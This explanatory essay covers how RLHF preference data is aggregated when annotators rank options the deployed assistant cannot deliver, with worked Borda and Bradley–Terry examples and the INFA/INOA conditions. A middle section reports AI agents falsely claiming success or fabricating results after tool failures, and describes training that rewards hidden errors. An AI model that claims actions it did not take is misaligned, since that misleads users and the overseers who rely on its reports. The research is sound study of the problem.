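# Aggregating human feedback when some options are unavailable to the AI system

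## How human feedback is aggregated, and where unavailable options enter

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgement. People compare candidate responses to the same request, and the developer combines their comparisons into a score that guides training. Sometimes the finished system cannot deliver one of the candidates because it lacks the ability, the tool or the permission. The developer then has to decide what to do with the comparisons that involve that candidate.

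For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a flight, but the assistant has no booking tool. One hundred annotators rank three responses: X books the flight, A gives the user instructions for booking it, and B drafts a message to a travel agent. Sixty annotators rank X first, A second and B third. The other forty rank B first, X second and A third. The developer combines the rankings with the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option one point for each option an annotator ranks below it.

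| Response | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: book the flight | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| B: draft a message to an agent | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| A: give instructions | 60 | 0 | 60 |

X comes first, but the assistant cannot book anything, so it falls back on B. If the 100 annotators had ranked only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. X's position in the rankings reverses that result. The 60 annotators who prefer A put it directly above B, which gives A a one-point lead in each of their rankings, 60 points in all. The other 40 put X between B and A, which gives B a two-point lead in each of theirs, 80 points in all.

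### From comparisons to a trained system

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three stages. First, the developer fine-tunes a language model, already trained on a large body of text, on good example answers. Next, the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, on people's comparisons of responses so that it can score any response. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to produce higher-scoring responses.

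To collect comparisons, the developer starts with a set of prompts and obtains two or more responses to each. These may be "handwritten or sampled" from a model (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*). Annotators then pick the response they prefer, which is much easier than writing an ideal one. If they rank several responses at once, the developer usually splits the ranking into pairs, so that X over A over B becomes three judgements: X over A, X over B, and A over B.

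To turn these judgements into numbers, the developer needs an assumption about how rewards relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If A and B are the only responses compared and 60% of annotators choose A, the formula matches that share when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Only the difference enters the formula, so rewards of 0.405 and 0 fit the comparisons as well as rewards of 10.405 and 10.

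Training finds that gap by minimising a loss. With a gap of g in A's favour, each annotator who chose A contributes log(1 + e^(−g)) and each who chose B contributes log(1 + e^g). Over the hundred annotators, the average loss is 0.693 at a gap of zero, falls to 0.673 at 0.405, and rises to 0.713 at a gap of 1. Widening the gap beyond 0.405 reduces the loss from the sixty who chose A, but increases the loss from the forty who chose B by more.

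Not every current system uses this formula directly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an NVIDIA language model, favours generative reward models, which write out reasoning about two responses before scoring them, on the ground that they generalise better than plain Bradley–Terry models. The version in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) takes the conversation and both responses as input, then predicts a score for each response and a ranking between them. Other methods skip the separate reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons. These methods all still learn from pairwise preferences, and most of the theory is still based on the Bradley–Terry model.

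The last stage can turn a modest gap into a lopsided policy. The developer rewards the system for high-scoring responses but also penalises it for drifting far from its starting behaviour. In the idealised case, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out, the trained system's probability of giving a response is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

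where the first factor is the probability before this stage and β sets how hard the developer pushes. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. With a reward gap of 0.405 and β = 1, it ends up giving A 60% of the time. With β = 5 it gives A 88% of the time. Had the reward model put B ahead by the same margin, the push would have gone just as strongly towards B.

The formula also shows that a response the starting model has no chance of producing still has probability zero after training, however high its reward. The reward for X therefore has no direct effect, but comparisons with X can still affect the trained model by changing the rewards of A and B.

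### Why combining comparisons is a form of voting

Halpern and colleagues argue that where annotators really disagree, fitting one reward model goes beyond estimation and settles whose judgement prevails. Conitzer and colleagues add that the usual pipeline does this opaquely, since nobody chose the voting rule as such. The booking case involves real disagreement, because some people want to keep control of the purchase and others want someone else to handle it. On another reading of RLHF, some responses are simply better, and the reward model averages out annotators' mistakes in recognising them. That may be fair for an arithmetic question, but it describes the booking case poorly, since it implies that the forty people who preferred the message to the travel agent mostly got it wrong.

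It is harder to say how much raters disagree in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, note that full agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report high agreement among annotators in a large NVIDIA dataset, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). However, they collected three to five judgements per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the comparison if even those were far apart. This filtering explains some of the agreement. A panel of three can also miss the balance of opinion. If three annotators were drawn at random from the hundred in the booking example, a majority of them would prefer B to A about 35% of the time.

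When feedback is aggregated by voting, the result can depend on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give 23 rankings of three options for which three well-known rules produce three different winners. The Borda rule matters most here because Bradley–Terry training, under idealised conditions, orders responses by their Borda scores. In this setting, a response's Borda score can be read as its average win rate against the other responses. X beats A in all 100 rankings and B in 60, an average of 80%. B beats each of the others in 40 rankings, an average of 40%. A never beats X and beats B in 60 rankings, an average of 30%. These averages are the totals in the table divided by 200, the most points a response could earn.

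According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent pipelines reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training. In the booking example, X would then beat both A and B, and A would beat B, so A would stay ahead of B. The reversal therefore depends on both the rule and the rankings, and a different rule may avoid it in this case but fail in another.

RLHF also differs from an ordinary election in ways that matter when some options are unavailable. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that an election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and that theorists often assume every voter ranks them all. In RLHF, each annotator sees a tiny sample from an unlimited space of responses, and the reward model must score responses that nobody has ranked. Because there is no official list of options, whoever assembles the data decides which responses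 are compared.

### The menu and the compared set

An available option is a response or action that the deployed system can produce or carry out. The voting literature usually calls such an option feasible. The menu is the set of available options at a particular decision, and the compared set is the set of options that annotators saw and ranked. In the booking example, the menu is A and B, and the compared set is X, A and B. Each ranking gives three pairwise judgements, two of which involve X, so the hundred rankings give 300 judgements, 200 of which involve an option that is not on the menu.

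An action counts as available only if the AI system can actually perform it. An assistant with no booking tool can still write that it has booked a flight, but X is the booking itself, and a false report of a booking would be a different and much worse option. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise when not to act, makes the same distinction. One of its categories covers tasks that an agent cannot complete with the available tools, whatever settings or order it tries. An agent fails such a task if it claims completion without mentioning the missing capability.

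### How the compared set outgrows the menu

Unavailable options most likely enter the feedback through responses that the deployed system didn't write. People have written some of the responses since the early days of RLHF, and a person can describe a service, or use knowledge, that the system lacks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, lists human-written alternatives among the possible sources of the losing response in a pair, along with earlier versions of the model and generators built to produce bad answers.

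Other models are now a larger source. The best-documented recent example is HelpSteer3-Preference, with more than 40,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues took prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations and generated responses with 17 models, always using two different models for the same prompt. One model had 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and another had 340 billion. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part in the annotation. Older datasets, such as HH-RLHF from 2022, used a narrower range of weaker models.

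Developers reuse such comparisons to train systems whose outputs were not among those compared. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* was trained on HelpSteer3 data and on votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a reward model on 82,000 pairs, some ranked by people and others built from the outputs of DeepSeek's models, and then using it to train a different model. The practice extends to data that no human ranked. *Olmo 3* (2025) pairs answers from Qwen3 32B, another developer's model, with deliberately worse ones.

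The trained system may be able to write the same response as another model, or may learn to, so a response is not unavailable merely because another model wrote it. But some responses are clearly unavailable. Liu and colleagues use a comparison in which an annotator asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. A system with no information later than Zuma's presidency, and no way to search, could give the preferred answer only by luck.

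Outside responses can also enter after the reward model is finished. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's developers trained one of their models by comparing each of its responses with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4, using a reward model. The reward model scores responses against several criteria, so the result is more than a count of wins. But if a developer scored each response only by the share of people who prefer it to a fixed reference, and that reference were X, A would score 0% and B would score 40%. The 60 to 40 majority for A over B would not affect these scores.

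Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online book on the method, reports, however, that comparisons work best when the responses come from the family of models being trained, and that pools of other models' answers work less well. If a developer follows this advice, the responses compared will be closer to the menu. It is unclear how often the leading companies do this, since they publish little about their data. Even the balance between human and AI feedback in their latest models is unknown.

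A menu can also shrink after the annotators have finished. In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) built about 4.5 million preference pairs for training tool use, each with a catalogue of the available tools. The better response calls the right tool correctly, while the worse one often contains a wrong argument or makes no call. The pairs are synthetic and were not ranked by humans, but a human would probably judge many of them the same way. If an operator later withdrew the tool, the better response would become impossible, but the pair would still count in its favour. NVIDIA's developers guard against this kind of mismatch in one part of their training by offering the same tools during data generation, training and evaluation in their financial research environment.

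Rules can make options unavailable in a similar way. Suppose annotators compare answers to medical questions and prefer those that name a dose, and a company then deploys the system under a rule against naming doses. The system may no longer give the preferred answers, but the comparisons that favored them stay in the data. Developers can prevent some of this by screening early. Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses before any annotator saw them, so HelpSteer3 offers little evidence that people commonly rank forbidden outputs. But early screening cannot account for rules that are added later or that apply only in one company's deployment.

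### Should opinions about X count?

In each of these cases, the developer has people's honest judgements about an option, X, that is unavailable to the assistant. The question is whether those judgements should affect the choice between A and B.

One reason to say no is that X may be in the data only by accident of how someone gathered the responses. Halpern and colleagues warn that learned rewards can reflect such accidents, particularly when the data contain many near-copies of one answer. Suppose the data included a second response that also books the flight, worded a little differently, and every annotator placed it directly below X. A would still have 60 points, but B would have 120, because each of the forty would rank B above three options instead of two. B's lead over A would grow from 20 points to 60, even though no annotator had changed their mind about A or B and the assistant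 could do the same things as before.

The case for counting X is that its position may indicate how strongly annotators prefer one response to another, which a ranking doesn't record directly. The sixty place nothing between A and B, while the forty place X between B and A, so the forty may mind getting A more than the sixty would mind getting B. Most voting rules use information of this sort, in large part because of Arrow's impossibility theorem. But this evidence is weak, because an annotator who found all three responses nearly equally good, and had to put them in some order, could have given the same ranking.

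## Establishing what the system can do and what annotators think it can do

Before deciding whether opinions about X should count, the developer has to establish that X is unavailable. In the booking example this is easy, because the assistant has no booking tool. Other cases take some testing, and the right test depends on why the option is unavailable. The system may lack the ability or the tool, a policy may forbid the option, the trained model may almost never produce it, or the option may be available only at times. The developer also needs to know what annotators believed the assistant could do, since someone who thinks it can book flights will judge its responses differently from someone who knows it can't.

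### Testing whether an option is available

The developer can test for a missing ability by having the system attempt the task many times, with the tools and permissions it will have in deployment, and checking the results directly. One success shows that the option is available at least sometimes. But even after 150 failures in a row, a true success rate of up to about 2% remains plausible at the 95% confidence level, and a better prompt might have worked.

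The list of tools shows whether a tool is missing, but another tool may do the same job. An assistant with a web browser but no booking tool might book through the airline's website. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, offer a way to find the tools a task needs. They had agents built on three models attempt each task, kept the successful runs, and treated any tool that appeared in all of them as critical. By removing the critical tools, they turned 1,036 solvable tasks into ones meant to be impossible. Human checkers confirmed over 94% of a sample of 283.

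The procedure may wrongly label a tool critical because none of the three agents found another way to do the task. It can also miss tools that are critical only in combination. If one agent books through an airline's API while another uses a browser, their runs share no tool, so the procedure labels nothing critical, although removing both tools would make booking impossible.

Asking the system whether it can do a task is a poor substitute for these tests. Cheng and colleagues prompted nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best, but still went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks; Qwen3.5-9B went ahead with 73.9%. On retail and airline customer service, the tasks closest to the booking example, the rates ranged from 25.2% to 99.1%. In one comparison, splitting the work between a planning model and an executing model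 cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. Newer models may do better, but a developer who controls the tools doesn't need to rely on the model's assessment of them.

Policy is different, because a system can often produce what its developer forbids. The developer has to read the rule and also try to make the system break it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests in which a grading model checks responses against the company's policies. On requests about non-violent crime, disguised to get around the safeguards, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models passed 93.4% of the time and broke the rules in the rest. A forbidden response is therefore unavailable only in the sense that the developer has ruled it out. If annotators liked it and the reward model learned to score it highly, training can push the system towards breaking the rule.

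The rule may also exclude less than it seems to. OpenAI trains its models to give as much help as policy allows, so on a restricted topic a general answer may be available when a detailed one isn't.

"Almost never produced" needs a cut-off. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) describe a test for finding prompts on which a model rarely gives an acceptable response, which a developer could adapt. They draw 150 responses and test whether the results rule out an acceptable rate above 5%, at a significance level of 1%. At these settings, a prompt counts as hard only if at most one of the 150 responses is acceptable. For a widely used assistant, 5% is probably far too high a cut-off for calling an option unavailable. A response that the assistant gives once in a thousand requests has an 86% chance of not appearing in 150 samples, but it would appear about a thousand times in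 every million requests.

The test's result also depends on when the developer runs it, because the final training stage can make a rare response much more likely. If a response has a probability of 0.1% before that stage, and its reward is one point above that of every other response, the idealised formula for the stage with β = 5 raises its probability to about 13%. The developer should therefore run the test on the trained system, but the result would have been useful earlier, before training the reward model.

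A single test reveals little about an option that is only sometimes available, so the developer needs to record how often it works in deployment. The record should include what the tool returned as well as whether it reported success, because a log of "ok" statuses alone would count a call as successful even if it returned unusable data. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 cases in which a tool returned nothing usable. Under a typical deployment prompt, the model was dishonest in 14.1% of its answers, either stating a value that the data couldn't support or inventing a policy or limitation as an excuse. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but rose as high as 45.3% when it reported "ok" and returned material such as redacted, outdated or corrupted data.

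### Using availability to choose an action

SayCan, a robot planner that Google researchers introduced in 2022, is an early method for using such estimates. A language model estimates how useful each of the robot's skills would be for carrying out an instruction, and a second model estimates the chance that the robot would succeed at that skill in its current situation. The planner multiplies the two numbers and picks the skill with the highest product. If booking a flight had a usefulness of 0.9 but a 2% chance of success, and giving instructions had a usefulness of 0.5 and a 95% chance, their scores would be 0.018 and 0.475, so the planner would give instructions. SayCanPay, a 2023 successor, also multiplies by an estimate of how much the step contributes to reaching the goal.

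If the developer knows for certain which actions are invalid, masking is simpler. The software sets the invalid actions' probabilities to zero and rescales the others. For example, if an assistant would choose X 50% of the time, B 30% and A 20%, masking X leaves B at 60% and A at 40%.

But masking doesn't change the ratio between B and A, so if the annotators' judgements about X have put B ahead, B stays ahead. Multiplying by the chance of success doesn't help either when A and B are equally likely to succeed. Both methods stop the assistant from attempting the impossible, but they don't correct the scores it has learned from comparisons with X.

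### Claiming an action without taking it

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark for what AI agents report after a tool fails, defines two terms for false reports. False success is an unsupported claim that an unavailable action succeeded, such as "I have booked your flight". Fabricated detail is concrete content for which the model never received the evidence, such as an invented confirmation number.

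In April 2025 the research group Transluce published an investigation of truthfulness in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. That August, OpenAI acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or reported finishing tasks it hadn't finished. In tests with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive. The rate for its successor, gpt-5-thinking, was 11%. OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't complete them.

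Other developers' models have the same problem. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) covers 11 widely used agents facing obstacles such as broken or missing tools. All of them had this problem, often guessing or simulating a result and then answering confidently without mentioning the obstacle. Two cases in *AgentDecept* (2026) are close to the booking example. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query allowance while cleaning up a Gmail account, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX ran into login and interface errors while returning an Amazon order, then made up return identifiers and claimed success. These two cases were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

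*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how often agents overclaim. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared the final reports with records of what each agent had opened. The work was feasible, but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. The GPT-5.6 models, which came after OpenAI's training on impossible tasks, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and designed them to be demanding, so everyday rates may well be lower.

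Annotators are only partly to blame for this. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that, among runs that ended in a wrong answer, the rate of fabricated tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models. It traces much of the fabrication to the surrounding software. A model would write a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without calling the tool, so the answer contained the result the model had expected.

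Still, annotators can make the problem worse if they can't check what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. A person who sees no error doesn't know whether the installation failed. If people tend to assume it worked, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues model the annotator as averaging a response's value over what might have happened. Suppose an annotator values a real booking at 3, instructions at 1 and a false claim of booking at −2. If she sees "I have booked your flight" and thinks it 80% likely to be true, she values the response at 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she then prefers it to the instructions 73% of the time. If she could see that the claim was false, she would prefer it only about 5% of the time. With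 these values, she prefers the false claim more than half the time whenever she thinks it more than 60% likely to be true.

Lang and colleagues use the term "overestimation error" for the difference between the apparent value of 2 and the real value of −2. They prove that, under certain conditions, if training on such judgements produces a suboptimal policy, that policy must make its results look better than they are, give up real value to make a good impression, or do both. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a similar pressure may explain their results, since a grader may rate an honest report of partial work below a claim of complete work, but they didn't test this explanation.

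The developer should therefore record the booking and the sentence claiming it was made as separate options. If the system can't make bookings, training can make only the sentence more likely. If the sixty annotators who put X first read that sentence and believed it, training on their rankings would teach the system to make a false claim.

### What annotators thought they were choosing from

A choice is evidence of a person's preferences only relative to the options they thought were available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this with a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

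The error enters through the standard model of choice, which generalises Bradley–Terry to more than two options:

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

Here C is the set of options the person chose from, c is the chosen option, θ describes what she values, and β measures how reliably she picks what she values most. The robot uses the formula in reverse to work out which values of θ would make her choice likely. The sum in the denominator runs over C, so if the robot has the wrong set (choice set misspecification), it draws the wrong conclusion about what she values from a sensible choice.

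Freedman and colleagues classify the errors with a letter and a number. In the A classes, the best option across the two sets was both available to the person and in the robot's assumed set. In the B classes, it was only in the robot's set. The number 1 means that the robot's set contains only some of the person's options, 2 means that it contains all of them and more, and 3 means that the sets overlap but each has something the other lacks. B1 can't occur because the person would have every option in the robot's set.

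To measure the damage, they simulated a person and a robot on four 20 × 20 grids. The robot started in the corner opposite the goal, and some squares contained lava. The true reward depended on reaching the goal, touching lava, and the number of steps. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in her set. The robot then inferred the reward twice, once with her real set and once with the wrong one, and planned a path each time. Regret is the true reward lost by using the wrong set, so negative regret means the mistake helped. Each class had 24 trials.

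| Class | Best option open to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Usual effect on the robot's confidence | Mean regret (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | Too confident | 0.04 (0.49) |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | Too unsure | −0.04 (0.49) |
| A3 | Yes | Partly overlapping | Too confident | −0.001 (0.60) |
| B2 | No | Too large | Too unsure | 0.228 (0.64) |
| B3 | No | Partly overlapping | No clear pattern | 2.059 (6.38) |

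Median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often made no difference to the robot's path. The mean for B3 is high because of a few cases with very large regret, the worst being 24.7.

Freedman and colleagues prove why A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly. If the person would choose the same option from either set, swapping her set with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. When each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse, the average regret is therefore zero. A developer who makes the same mistake throughout a dataset can't rely on this result, because the reversed pairs never occur.

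In B3, the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. In one example, the person had only two paths to choose from, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained the path she chose and shorter paths that touched less lava, but not the path she rejected. To the robot, she appeared to have chosen the path that was longest and touched the most lava. It concluded that she liked lava and long journeys, when she wanted to avoid both. In the corresponding B2 example, the robot's set also included the path she had rejected, so the robot correctly inferred that she disliked lava, but it still got her attitude to long journeys wrong.

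Random sets are artificial, so Freedman and colleagues also tried a more natural mistake on a fifth grid. The simulated person assumed that a path had to end at the goal, so she never considered avoiding the lava by not going to the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that she had considered and rejected this option, which produced a regret of 0.666.

The same reversal could happen with the booking assistant. An annotator might prefer X to B, B to A, and A to a refusal, but see only A and the refusal on her screen, so she picks A. If the developer records her as having chosen from X, B and A, she will seem to like A best of the three, when she likes it least. Ordinary pairwise comparisons offer some protection, because the developer knows which two responses were on the screen. But that record doesn't show whether the annotator read both, or whether she dismissed one because she thought the system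 couldn't do what it described.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. I would treat this as a fallback, since B2 also involves too large a set and did some harm. Asking annotators what they thought was possible would address the problem more directly.

### Telling annotators, and letting them reject everything

The most direct remedy is to tell annotators what the system can do. In Lang and colleagues' model, the gap between apparent and real value disappears on average if the person knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about it. No annotator meets those conditions, but in a simple case one fact may be enough. An annotator who knows that the assistant has no way to book flights will be certain that "I have booked your flight" is false, and its value to her falls from 2 to −2. If the assistant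 has a booking tool that sometimes fails, she also needs a record of what the tool did on that occasion.

Explaining a system's limits to the public can be difficult. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the American public to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They tried to educate pilot participants about the technology but still had problems with the data, so they screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI. For communities with little exposure to it, they recommend a more extensive explanation of what such systems can and can't do. Annotators also need to know which question they are answering. If asked "Which response would you most like?", they may put X first, but if asked "Which should this assistant give?", they should leave it out. A developer that wants both answers should ask for them separately.

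Another remedy is to let annotators reject every response. In an ordinary comparison, someone who dislikes both A and B still has to pick one, and the result looks the same as a choice between two good responses. Rho and Lee add a "reject all" answer and fix its reward at zero. The chance of choosing response i becomes

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for rejection. A positive reward now means that people tend to prefer the response to rejection, and a negative reward means the reverse. The Bradley–Terry model can't make this distinction, because it fixes only the gaps between rewards.

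Suppose 100 annotators may choose A, B or neither. If 48 choose A, 32 choose B and 20 choose neither, the reward is ln(48/20) = 0.875 for A and ln(32/20) = 0.470 for B. If instead 24 choose A, 16 choose B and 60 choose neither, the rewards are −0.916 and −1.322. The gap between A and B is 0.405 in both cases, the same as in a plain 60 to 40 vote. But in the second case, the assistant would do better to say that it can't help.

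Rho and Lee tested the idea on a small language model that wrote positive film reviews. They compared two ways of using the new reward model. The ordinary method generated 32 responses and took the one with the highest score. The stricter method generated 16, accepted the highest-scoring one if its score passed a threshold, and otherwise generated 16 more and applied a higher threshold. The threshold rises because, with more responses, a bad one is more likely to get a high score by chance.

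The stricter method cut the number of unacceptable responses that the system accepted from 210 to 63, but it also lowered the share of acceptable responses accepted from 95.4% to 65.7%. (The reported outcomes add up to 2,000, although Rho and Lee describe 1,000 test prompts.) Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection. Passing the request to a human agent may be fine for customer service but too expensive for a free chatbot.

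The experiment used a program that rates the sentiment of text, with some random noise added, instead of human annotators, so the results don't show how people would use a "reject all" button. In the booking example, one person might reject A and B because both are useless, and another because she believes the assistant could book the flight if it tried. The button therefore works best alongside a clear statement of what the system can do. Developers also have to keep the rejections. According to Rho and Lee, annotators for an earlier NVIDIA dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, could mark both responses as invalid, but its developers left those examples out of training.

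### Who draws up the list

Whoever decides which options annotators rank can affect the result without changing anyone's opinion. In the booking example, B beats A under the Borda rule if X is on the list, and A beats B if it isn't. A developer could therefore get the outcome they prefer by including or excluding X. They could defend including it as respecting what people want, or excluding it as respecting what the system can do.

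Collective Constitutional AI shows how such decisions arise in practice. Huang and colleagues, from the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic, recruited 1,002 US adults, who contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained. Most grounds for removal, such as duplication, nonsense and offensive content, were unrelated to feasibility. But the moderators also removed as irrelevant "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model couldn't do so, and a statement that the AI should keep up with current events, because that would take more than a change to the written principles used in training. Huang and colleagues don't say how many statements were removed for such reasons.

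The reasons for the two removals differ. The model couldn't report a crime, and this method of training couldn't keep it up to date with the news, although a search tool might have. Both judgements also depend on the system at the time. An assistant that can send email could report a crime, and its developer would then have to decide whether it should. Removing the option would then reflect the developer's preference rather than the system's limits, and the public might reasonably expect a say.

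As precautions, Huang and colleagues set the moderation criteria in advance, rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could, and published anonymised data from the process. Participants also supplied most of the statements. The organisers began with only 21 examples, seven of them taken directly from principles Anthropic already used. A developer could go further by publishing each exclusion with its reason and the test behind it, and by listing what the system can't do separately from what the company won't allow. Outsiders could then challenge a claim that the system can't do a task by showing it doing the task, but they would need a different kind of argument against a company rule.

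## Choosing which independence condition to enforce

A developer who knows the assistant can't book flights still has to decide whether annotators' opinions of booking may affect the choice between giving instructions and drafting a message. Voting theorists approach such questions by setting conditions that a rule for combining rankings must meet. The two most relevant conditions each seem reasonable, but together they exclude almost every acceptable rule.

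### INFA and INOA

Both conditions take their names from Karni and Schmeidler (1976), *Independence of Nonfeasible Alternatives, and Independence of Nonoptimal Alternatives*. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, restates them in the same framework. There are at least three options, and each of n people ranks all of them. Let Q = (Q₁, …, Qₙ) be the list of rankings and M the menu. A rule f picks one option from the menu, f(M, Q).

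Independence of non-feasible alternatives (INFA) requires that, for any two lists of rankings Q and Q′,

$$\text{if } Q_i \text{ and } Q'_i \text{ agree on } M \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } f(M,Q) = f(M,Q').$$

Only people's preferences among the options on the menu may affect the choice. If some annotators in the booking example changed their minds about X but not about A and B, the assistant's choice between A and B would have to stay the same.

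Independence of non-optimal alternatives (INOA) requires that, for any smaller menu M′ contained in M,

$$\text{if } f(M,Q) \in M', \text{ then } f(M',Q) = f(M,Q).$$

Removing options that the rule didn't choose must not change its choice. In a joke attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner breaks this condition. He orders apple pie when offered apple or blueberry, then switches to blueberry when he hears that there is also cherry.

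INFA concerns different rankings on the same menu, while INOA concerns different menus under the same rankings. INOA doesn't settle what the assistant should do when it loses X in the booking example, because X won among the three options and the assistant now has to choose something else. INOA would apply if the assistant had picked A or B while booking was possible and then lost the booking tool.

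### Arrow's condition and its many names

Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern voting theory, studied rules that combine people's rankings into one ranking of all the options, which he called a social ordering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the usual modern statement of his independence condition concerns pairs of options. If each person's preference between A and B is the same in two lists of rankings, the social ordering must place A and B in the same order for both lists. Opinions about a third option X can't affect that order, even if X is available.

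Arrow stated the condition in terms of choices. If two lists of rankings order the options on a menu identically, the best options on that menu must be the same under both. For rules that always produce an ordering, this version is equivalent to the pairwise one. If the order of each pair depends only on opinions about that pair, then the best options on any menu depend only on opinions about the options on that menu. Conversely, applying the choice version to menus of two options gives the pairwise version.

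The choice version looks just like INFA, but Arrow applied it to choices that come from a single social ordering. Those choices satisfy INOA automatically, since the best option on a menu is still the best after other options are removed. INFA alone doesn't require a single ordering, so a rule can satisfy it while treating each menu separately. The rule can also use opinions about a third option to decide between two others when that option is on the menu, which the pairwise condition forbids.

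All of these conditions have been called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem* (Man and Takayama, 2012) matches up some of the terms. INFA is the condition Arrow called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and other writers call it independence of infeasible alternatives. INOA is also known as Arrow's Choice Axiom or strong stability. For rules that pick a single option, INOA is the same as a consistency condition that some economists in the 1950s called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In statistics, the phrase means that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available.

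The shared name is understandable because each condition stops a third option from affecting a choice between two others. But a developer who reads that a method "satisfies IIA" needs to find out whether the condition covers changes in people's opinions, changes in the available options, or both.

### The candidate who dies after the vote

Some of the confusion goes back to Arrow's example, in which voters hand in their rankings and then a candidate dies. Arrow thought the officials should delete the dead candidate's name from every ranking and use the shortened rankings to choose among the other candidates. Otherwise, the result could depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day.

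Arrow's condition compares two lists of rankings, but nobody's preferences change in the example of the dead candidate, so it has one list and two sets of candidates. Hansson (1973) argued in *The independence condition in the theory of social choice* that Arrow had confused his condition with a different one. Man and Takayama make a similar point. They match Arrow's definition to INFA, but regard this example and a second one as violations of a condition about shrinking the set of candidates, and therefore of INOA.

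The second example does concern INOA. Two voters rank four candidates P, Q, R, S, and a third ranks them R, S, P, Q. Under the Borda rule, P wins with 7 points to R's 5. If Q drops out and the officials recount, P and R tie with 4 points each. Every voter prefers P to Q, and no voter changes their ranking of P, R and S, yet removing Q deprives P of an outright win.

Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman took the contrary view in 1991. Their work supports one defense of Arrow, which reads his condition as also covering elections with different lists of candidates. The order of A and B would then have to be the same whenever voters' preferences between them are the same, whatever other names are on the ballot. On this reading, the example is apt, because the ballots with and without the dead candidate's name must lead to the same result. But this condition is stronger than the one in most textbooks,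 which keeps the list of candidates fixed.

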